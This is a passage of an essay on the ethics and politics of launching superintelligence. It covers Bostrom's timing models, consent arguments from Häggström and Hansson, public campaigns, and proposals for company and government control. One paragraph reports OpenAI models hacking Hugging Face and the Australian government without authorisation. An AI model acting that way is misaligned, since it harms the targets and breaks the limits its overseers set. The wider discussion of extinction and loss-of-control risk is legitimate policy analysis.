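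Bostrom also considers tests that give some evidence of how dangerous the finished system is. With such tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, this plan delays the launch by an average of 1.5 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, the plan brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the risk slightly. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

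People alive now would lose much less by waiting if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. One forum commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models safety progress in great detail. The criticism is fair because such a breakthrough could change the answer more than discounting or risk aversion does. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though less advanced AI might speed it up. He saw that possibility as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

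Bostrom also worries that a real pause might lead developers to move to less careful countries, or that a temporary ban might become permanent and nobody would ever get the benefits. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### The old, the sick and the young

An average wait hides a conflict between people who expect to live only a few more years and people who expect to live for decades. Suppose the risk from launching advanced AI starts at 50 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, someone with a life expectancy of 8 more years should favour launching at once, someone with 40 more years should favour waiting 9.4 years, and someone with 60 should favour waiting almost 13.

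Young people have even more reason to wait than these figures suggest. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of dying that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Another year's delay therefore makes the launch safer without reducing her life expectancy, though her grandfather might die before it happens. If she cares only about living longer, she should want to wait as long as research is still reducing the danger, at least until her own risk of dying begins to rise.

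Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI than people who are comfortable and secure. A young woman with terminal cancer has little to lose from an early launch, and someone who is miserable has more to gain from a better life.

Children born during the wait don't count on the narrow person-affecting view, because they don't exist yet. But about 130 million children are born each year, so after a ten-year wait more than a billion people would face the launch without anyone having considered their interests. Most of them would have long lives ahead and so, like other young people, would have reason to want a safer launch.

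People might also care about one another's prospects. A grandfather might accept a delay for his granddaughter's sake, but she might want an earlier launch for his. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for the worse off, would usually favour a shorter wait. The worse off tend to have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them are too old or ill to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, even though their populations are younger, because they die earlier. The argument works only if poor people would get the new medicine.

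The best time to launch advanced AI also depends on who counts as worse off. Counting people with fewer years left as worse off gives priority to the old and favours an earlier launch, while counting people who have lived for less time so far as worse off gives priority to the young and favours a later one. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived for less time so far.

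He thinks it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans, which would give these two equal claims. In rich countries, today's young people can expect to live longer in total than most of today's old people, because medicine will have more time to improve. Comparing total lifespans therefore gives the old somewhat more weight, and again shortens the wait.

The "full cup" view would lengthen it considerably. On this view, a life is full at about seventy. Dying before then is bad, but living much longer adds little, so even centuries of extra life would hardly count as a benefit, although a better life still would. The young would also get priority, because they could still miss out on a full life. If a launch failed, a 10-year-old would lose decades that matter, while an 80-year-old would lose almost nothing that counts.

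Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now often brings pain, loneliness and declining health. If everyone could be young and healthy again, with their friends still alive, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at seventy. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Researchers asked how much of a remaining year the patients would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up at most a month. Their relatives and others who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

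The study is good evidence against the view that 80-year-olds have had enough life. But it doesn't show that someone's 900th year would be worth as much to them as their 30th. A more moderate view, that extra years gradually count for less, may be right. Bostrom's models allow for some of this through risk aversion, but they don't give the young extra priority for not yet having had a full life.

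### What people actually want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom mostly counts how long and how well people live and leaves out what they want. Häggström suggests asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He expects that most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to expose people to such a risk on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

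Häggström has no survey to support his prediction, and people's first reaction to a strange offer may not reflect their considered preferences. Many might answer differently if a doctor had just told them they had six months to live. Still, he is right that the models can't explain why someone would refuse the gamble even after understanding the odds. One common reason would be concern for future generations. Bostrom argues that people's concerns for one another cancel out, but his argument covers only people who are already alive, and nobody in the distant future can want an earlier launch for our sake.

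The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected in the forum discussion that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit compared the model to surgery in which a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's preferences.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this way of counting as correct, or as his overall view. He sees it as one component of a fuller view, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of representatives of different moral theories. He thinks that when ethics is complicated, it helps to study one part at a time. As for the surgery, a patient who has the final say can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the odds.

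This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it limits what the results can show. Someone who gives the narrow view a few votes in the parliament would also have to weigh the impersonal view, which favours waiting much longer. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for going faster and ignore its limits. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems.

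Commenters disagreed about how much people care about the future of humanity. One argued that people care much more about themselves and their living relatives, and pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. He also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another commenter replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Both could be right, because people can care less about future people and still care about them, while the narrow view requires that they not care at all.

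That commenter also applied the argument to earlier generations. Suppose people in 1800 had been offered a 5 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of extinction. Their life expectancy under the offer would have been 70 more years, far more than they had left, so on the simplest model they should have accepted. If they had, probably nobody alive today would have been born.

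### Killing 97 per cent of people

Another forum critic used one of Bostrom's footnotes to attack the 97 per cent figure. The footnote says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people whom a launch would kill. Imagine that a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 more years. If chance decided who survived, each person would have a 3 per cent chance of a very long life beforehand, as in the original gamble. The simplest model therefore treats the two as equally good. It would accept both, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect without a launch. Yet most people would find a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people horrifying.

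The critic thinks anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the original gamble worse. If 97 per cent of people die, the survivors can have children and rebuild, which is impossible if everyone dies. Someone who judges choices only by each existing person's prospects does not count this difference.

Bostrom answered that he had never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The figure comes from his simplest model, and means only that launching would raise life expectancy under that model's assumptions. His later models include some of the considerations that the simplest one leaves out. He added that there may be a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technology to progress, and that some people would object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had started with the same chance.

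The critic replied that the later models also allow very large risks. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of it a year, the best time to launch in these models is when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 per cent. Bostrom is right that nobody should quote 97 per cent as his recommendation, but replacing it with 32 or 21 per cent doesn't answer the objection. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also a weaker defence for a company that knowingly launches a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because the company would be doing far more than standing aside.

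Other commenters pointed out that the models include no outcome worse than death. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they could force everyone else into permanent servitude, which might be worse than dying. Counting such outcomes would make an early launch less attractive even to someone who cared only about themselves.

The same critic also tested how much the results depend on complete indifference to future generations. In Bostrom's first timing model, with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8 months before launch, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up 10 per cent of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008 years. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent.

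A fairly small concern for the future is therefore enough to lengthen the wait from months to more than a decade. But the delay would not affect everyone equally. At the present rate, about 680 million people would die during those 11 years, most of them old or ill, and the extra safety would come too late to help them.

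## Whether a risk to everyone requires consent

A grandfather who wants superintelligence soon and a granddaughter who would rather wait can't both get what they want. Bostrom's models can be used to work out what each of them should prefer, but not whether a launch requires their consent. Häggström complained that Bostrom never mentions consent, and had already argued in 2025 that AI companies should not risk everyone's lives without it.

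### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, and almost anyone would say no.

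Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a model called GPT-5. Häggström thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Much more is at stake, since the model could be useful to millions of people but a rogue AI could kill eight billion. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly anyone.

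He is probably right about the first and the last. The size of the stakes is less clear-cut, because the possible benefits are larger too. If one passenger were having a heart attack, getting to hospital five minutes sooner might be worth a 1 per cent risk, but the driver should still ask the others before taking it.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't show that the release was justified. A driver who clears the gap has still gambled with his passengers' lives. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes the same point with an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The bridge happens to hold. If we judged her only by the result, we would have to say she made the right decision.

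### A one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

Häggström thinks this is a lot of deaths for a single product, and that it should weigh heavily in the decision. But he doesn't treat it as conclusive, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If we also count future people, using Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström considers this step unnecessary, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

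The model kills either nobody or all of us, so no possible outcome matches the expected number of deaths, as with the catastrophe in Curran's example. Expected deaths are easier to interpret on the roads, because chance evens out over many accidents. In an example from Hansson, compulsory seat belts would lower a region's expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, and about 100 more people would survive each year.

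The figure also leaves out the people who die while we wait. At the present rate, 8,000 people die every 68 minutes. If a system could end all these deaths, launching it 68 minutes earlier would save as many lives as a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be expected to take. GPT-5 couldn't do this, so the comparison is no defence of OpenAI. But we can't tell from a figure of 8,000 whether a risk is worth taking unless we also know the benefits of taking it.

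### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*. A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

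Häggström treats the parameter more broadly, as the highest risk of extinction from AI development that someone would tolerate. He doesn't give his own, except to say that it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10 per cent or more. He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new model from OpenAI's competitors. The chance of surviving 35 such releases, if the risks are independent, is

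0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493,

so humanity would be slightly more likely to die out than to survive. To keep the total risk to 2 per cent, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700. The companies would also have to divide this allowance among themselves, since they are all endangering the same people.

The risks are probably not independent, though. Suppose the danger depends entirely on whether current training methods produce AI systems with hostile goals. If they don't, every release is safe, and 35 releases are no more dangerous than one. Surviving the early releases would then be good evidence that the later ones are safe. But it would be weaker evidence if the later models were much more capable, because a system may need to be very capable to do this sort of damage. Häggström is right that the risks add up, though nobody can say how quickly.

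Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent risk once, in exchange for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and no single AI release offers anything like that. His figure also describes only what he would accept. Someone else's limit might be one in a million, or zero, and Aaronson can't accept a higher risk on their behalf.

### A veto for everyone

Medicine usually respects such differences by asking each person. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential for medical research. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, this requirement can set back everyone's health. If nobody volunteers to test a drug that would help many people, researchers may not force anyone to take it.

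Releasing a dangerous AI system looks a lot like an experiment on the whole world, but applying the rule that subjects must consent would let any one person stop the project. A drug trial can go on without a patient who refuses to join, whereas no one can be left out of a risk of human extinction while everyone else goes ahead.

Hansson shows what would happen if we required everyone's consent for every risk. You could forbid me to drive in your town because I might run you over, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might harm my lungs. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Häggström takes the resulting dilemma from Hansson's later work. If every person has a veto, no large project can proceed, and if they don't, some people will face risks they never agreed to. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement without vetoes informed consent, since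 nobody has the right to opt out.

Giving people a veto only over risks of extinction might avoid the stalemate, since driving cars and lighting coal fires would not need everyone's consent. The veto would have to apply only above some minimum probability, because, as Häggström notes, even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A minimum of one in a billion, for example, might work well enough in practice. The more serious problem is that one person could still block something that nearly everyone else wanted. If a project had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone but would very probably prevent a nuclear war, it is hard to believe that a single objector should be able to stop it.

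Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't fit projects of this size. He asks instead for the population's collective consent, given democratically. In his view the companies would need this even if nobody died, because their plans would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw neither.

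### Majority votes, hypothetical consent and fair exchange

A majority vote gives people a say without giving each of them a veto. But even if everyone in the world could vote, just over four billion people could impose a risk of death on almost four billion others. In practice, about a quarter of the people alive are under 15 and would have no vote.

Democracies impose risks on minorities, for example by licensing nuclear power stations. Minorities can accept this partly because they can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. Nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction, so a majority's authority seems weakest for this kind of risk.

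People who call for a vote on whether to take the risk could lose it. Häggström told a reader of his blog that people should at least be asked for permission "before we set the world on fire". The reader said he would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a good chance of lives lasting 1,000 years, and would seriously consider 20 per cent. He advised Häggström not to take the result of a referendum for granted.

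Another solution is hypothetical consent, which depends on what people *would* agree to. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, and Taurek used it to justify sending the Coast Guard to the larger group of islanders. Harsanyi also relied on it when he asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls asked a similar question but thought people would choose to make the worst position in society as good as possible.

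Suppose superintelligence had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 95 per cent chance of making every life twice as good. If an ordinary life is worth 1 and death is worth 0, Harsanyi's people would calculate an expected value of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and accept the gamble. People who looked only at the worst that could happen to them would compare 0 with 1 and refuse. Hansson concludes that an imagined agreement can't tell us which risks are acceptable unless we have already chosen an attitude to risk. It is also strange to rely on imagined agreement, as doctors do with unconscious patients, when most of the people whom AI endangers can say what they want.

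Some philosophers have also considered implied consent, which people give through their behaviour. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong discusses it alongside explicit and hypothetical consent for projects that would cool the whole planet. He warns against assuming that only explicit consent is enough, because that assumption depends on a particular ideal of politics. For AI, though, it is hard to say which behaviour would count as consent. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails hasn't agreed to a risk of extinction, and she would face the same risk if she stopped.

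Hansson prefers to replace consent with a fair exchange of risks. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what conditions can override it. A total benefit greater than the risk isn't enough, because that would let us endanger one person to enrich another. But if each risk had to benefit the person who faced it, your neighbours could stop you driving, since your trips do nothing for them.

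The solution is to consider the whole practice. If everyone may drive, each person accepts a small danger from other drivers and can drive in return. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory that makes something only I use, while I live near one that makes something only you use. Such a system could still be unfair if one class of people did all the dangerous work and gained very little from it. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

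This is a good explanation of why I may drive past your house without asking, but its conditions aren't met in the case of superintelligence. Most people don't impose any comparable risk on AI companies in return, and nobody has guaranteed them a fair share of the benefits. The companies' staff would also die in a catastrophe, but they stand to become much richer than most people if all goes well.

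If governments did guarantee everyone a fair share, and the risk were small enough, Hansson's rule could permit a launch that many people opposed. Someone would then have to judge what was to each person's advantage. A woman who doesn't want to live for 1,000 years could reasonably object if an official counted those years as a benefit to her. The rule is therefore better suited to judging a project's terms than to replacing the need to ask people. It would work best alongside a vote, because a majority has a much stronger case for proceeding if the terms are also fair to those who voted against the project.

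### The case for going ahead without consent

Opponents of requiring consent can point out that people also die because of delays they never agreed to. This is why Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If a healthy majority votes to delay a system that might have cured cancer, the patients who die in the meantime didn't consent to the delay. A rule that requires consent for acting but not for waiting seems to favour people who are likely to survive the delay.

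History also appears to support the opponents' view. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet, all of which caused enormous upheavals, and what right anyone has now to take AI away from the people who want it. He also thinks public resistance can do great damage. He argues that activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain that they were saving the world, increased its dependence on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change.

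The last objection is to Häggström's own solution. People can consent only for themselves, so a majority can't consent for a minority. Even if two of the three passengers in the taxi vote to jump the gap, the driver shouldn't do it. Building superintelligence because a majority voted for it would seem to wrong the people who voted against it in the same way.

The argument from history is the weakest of these. Inventors rarely asked permission, but it doesn't follow that they didn't need it. People could also respond to earlier technologies after seeing their effects, which they couldn't do after an extinction. Governments introduced speed limits and seat belts, and they banned leaded petrol decades after drivers had begun using it. The reader of Häggström's blog also observed that most decisions in history were made without consent. Häggström could have given this reply, but he didn't respond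 to that point.

A closer precedent is the first nuclear bomb test, in July 1945. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on their calculations still called further work "highly desirable". The public knew nothing about the risk, perhaps because of wartime secrecy, but few people would want AI companies to follow that example.

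The argument about waiting is stronger, and Häggström has only a partial answer. A patient may accept a deadly risk for herself, as in Bostrom's surgery, but not for her neighbours. Medical researchers don't force people into trials, even when more people will die as a result. So failing to save someone is different from endangering someone else to save them. But a government that bans superintelligence also stops others from trying to save people.

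This answer also becomes less convincing as the risk gets smaller. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, and the system would probably cure most diseases, a healthy person who insisted on waiting would be asking a great deal of the dying. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others can override a refusal. Something similar might be true of AI if waiting were clearly worse for the people at risk. Häggström thinks that developers must show before deployment that the danger is small, and that they have failed to. If he is right that the risk is above 10 per cent, the case for overriding a refusal is very weak.

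Häggström doesn't answer the argument about minorities. He concedes that a vote isn't informed consent, but still calls it collective consent. A vote might provide legitimate authority, which can bind people who disagree, but whether any institution has that authority over a risk to the whole world is a separate problem. The argument doesn't support the companies, though, because if four billion voters can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, the directors of one company certainly can't.

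### The demand for public support

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, made the demand for consent a public campaign. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

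The two conditions are separate, so even a system that scientists agreed was safe would need public support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out the need for public support. The statement doesn't define strong public support. It could mean a majority in one country, a majority in most countries or something closer to unanimity, and the definition would determine who has the power to refuse.

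The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because people who didn't choose the status quo may have had no firm opinion. The poll is still fairly good evidence that the companies lacked public support in the United States, though it provides little evidence about the other 96 per cent of the world's population.

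The campaign has grown since then, but no government has adopted the prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000 soon after the launch, and the statement's website has since shown more than 71,000. That is fewer than one in 100,000 people, so the signatures are much weaker evidence of public opinion than the poll. In March 2026, American teachers' and actors' unions and several religious groups joined the institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures through Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, which repeats both conditions almost word for word.

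More recent demands focus on slowing AI down. In September 2026, after heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models, Brakel (2026) responded for the institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement promoted by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver its signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. The statement does not require public support, so governments could satisfy it without asking the public whether to build superintelligence.

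Émile Torres, by contrast, makes consent the main issue. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of talking about respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. The companies could reply that they are not breaking the law, and that elected governments could stop them but have chosen not to. This is a fair reply to the word "tyrannical", but a government's failure to act is poor evidence that its citizens have consented. Even if the United States government had explicitly given permission, it could have spoken for only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

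## Who should decide about advanced AI

According to the all-affected principle in political philosophy, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under this principle, no single country could decide alone on a risk to the whole world. Robert Goodin (2007) argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that nobody can list the affected people in advance, because who they are depends on which options are available and which one is chosen. To be safe, we would therefore have to give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Giving everybody a vote would be absurd for a town's parking rules, but much less so for a technology that could kill or enrich everyone alive.

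People may have very different amounts at stake, though. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes. This may not protect someone who stands to lose a lot. In the policy for a hundred people, the loser would get 50 votes and each of the 99 gainers 2, so the policy would still pass by 198 votes to 50. If everyone votes for their own interest, weighting votes by stakes gives the same result as adding up welfare. Someone facing a severe loss therefore also needs limits on what a majority may do to her.

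Four groups could plausibly claim authority over whether and how fast anyone builds advanced AI:

| Who decides | Whose interests they represent | Whom they leave out | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Owners, and customers to some extent | People who neither invest nor buy | Boards, shareholders, courts and regulators |
| Elected governments | Their own citizens, especially voters | Foreigners, and mostly children and future people | Voters, legislatures and courts |
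| Citizens chosen by lot | A cross-section of the population | People who decline to take part, and small groups that the draw misses | Mainly whoever set up the assembly |
| The world's public | Every adult now alive | Children and future people | Nobody |

### The companies that build it

Companies now make most of these decisions. They know their own systems best, and they can act quickly. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Few legislatures could have acted that fast, but a company can also drop such a rule just as quickly.

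Knowing the most about a technology also doesn't give anyone the right to decide for everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), suggests a reply to experts who think it does: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Amodei largely agrees. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked him who had elected him and Sam Altman, and Amodei answered that no one had. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes him as wanting fewer of these decisions left to the heads of AI companies. A year later, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Amodei's angry reply of 25 November, in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic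 processes".

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, by the journalist Lovely (2026), collects remarks in which Amodei comes close to explaining why voters shouldn't decide about advanced AI now. In February 2026, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values. He said he wouldn't do this yet because "the legislative process is so slow". In September, CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred joint oversight by several elected governments, but said this would be "the work of years".

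Lovely objects that a democratic process for something this important would start with whether to build it at all, but Amodei has already made that decision and the public can only comment on what follows. Lovely also notes that Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, in which case oversight that takes years to set up would come too late. He compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

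The point about timing is hard to answer because it relies on Amodei's own forecasts. Lovely is less fair about how much power Amodei would give up. The New Republic reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed giving the government "the power to block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky, which is much more than a right to comment. However, a regulator that can only block deployment acts after a company has built the model, so the proposal would not settle Lovely's question about whether to build the model at all.

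Lovely also says that no public would vote for AI designed to replace human labour. That may be true, but how people voted would depend on what they were offered in return. A generous income for everyone might change many people's minds.

Reason (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that regulation would help Anthropic by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. Many kinds of regulation carry this risk. Drug trials, for example, favour big companies, but few people would abolish them for that reason. A law could also exempt small developers whose models aren't powerful enough to be very dangerous.

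Anthropic has an internal check on its leaders. In TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, Amodei says the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove most of the board, and can remove him through the board. That could stop a reckless chief executive. But the trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no more control over them than over Amodei.

### Accepting "some bad things"

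Altman has been more open about the losses he thinks people should accept. On a Politico podcast in October 2026, he was asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Altman said he would not severely restrict access to AI even to guarantee no major hacks, no misuse and no scams. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good with AI than harm.

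But while he would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, he would not accept "the really catastrophic risk". He also argued that tight restrictions could go badly wrong by denying people the benefits of AI and control over their own future.

Much of Altman's argument is reasonable. Telephones make fraud easier, and hardly anyone would give them up for that reason. But he weighs good against harm by adding up different people's gains and losses. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam is not compensated when a student elsewhere gets a better AI tutor. She may benefit from AI in other ways, which makes the exchange fairer, as in Hansson's account of why we may all drive despite the risk to others. It would be fairer still if AI companies contributed to a fund for victims.

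Someone also has to decide which risks are bounded. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government without authorisation. One could treat these incidents as limited harms, or as early signs that companies may lose control of much more capable systems. OpenAI has the best information about what happened, but it would lose a lot of money if it had to stop, which is a good reason to let somebody else decide.

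### A limit on how far AI can exceed people

In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to draw the line. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes compared with people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, sets out their two principles:

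1. AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits can rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.
2. Before crossing each new threshold of capability, a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

Altman and Brockman argue that humans could be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were exactly right. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future.

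They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for all models.

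Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work together on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. A company could build a much more dangerous model while staying within the limit.

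The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a company that couldn't show its safeguards worked would have to stop. But the limits could keep rising indefinitely, and the proposal relies on AI companies to agree on them. A company that refused to join could carry on. Those that joined would together decide how much risk everyone else should bear, which gives the public no more say than when each company decides alone.

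### Elected governments

A government can fine a company that breaks its rules, and voters can remove a government that regulates badly. But so far, the rules in the United States have mostly been voluntary. In September 2026, Brockman and other AI executives signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards for the industry.

Members of Congress had made three stronger proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

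- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

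Compulsory approval, which Schiff proposes, keeps a model off the market until officials are satisfied, whereas a government that can only block models has to act in time to stop a release. This difference matters when officials are short of staff or evidence.

Approval before release may still come too late for some dangers. Amodei's main worry in November was recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, and a company could do that without releasing anything. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this, because it covers the growth of capabilities and would let officials see what happens inside AI companies. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Anthropic's new waiting period is 14 days.

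Voters would have only indirect control over any of these regulators. The president appoints the commerce secretary, with the Senate's approval, and can dismiss them at any time. An American who thought the regulator was too lenient could vote against the president, but would also have to consider taxes, immigration and other issues. Governments can also act without much public discussion. TweakTown reports that the United States banned exports of Anthropic's most powerful models after Amazon, an investor in the company, called the White House about the models' vulnerabilities. The ban may have been justified, but a process that other people can take part in would be much better than a private warning to officials.

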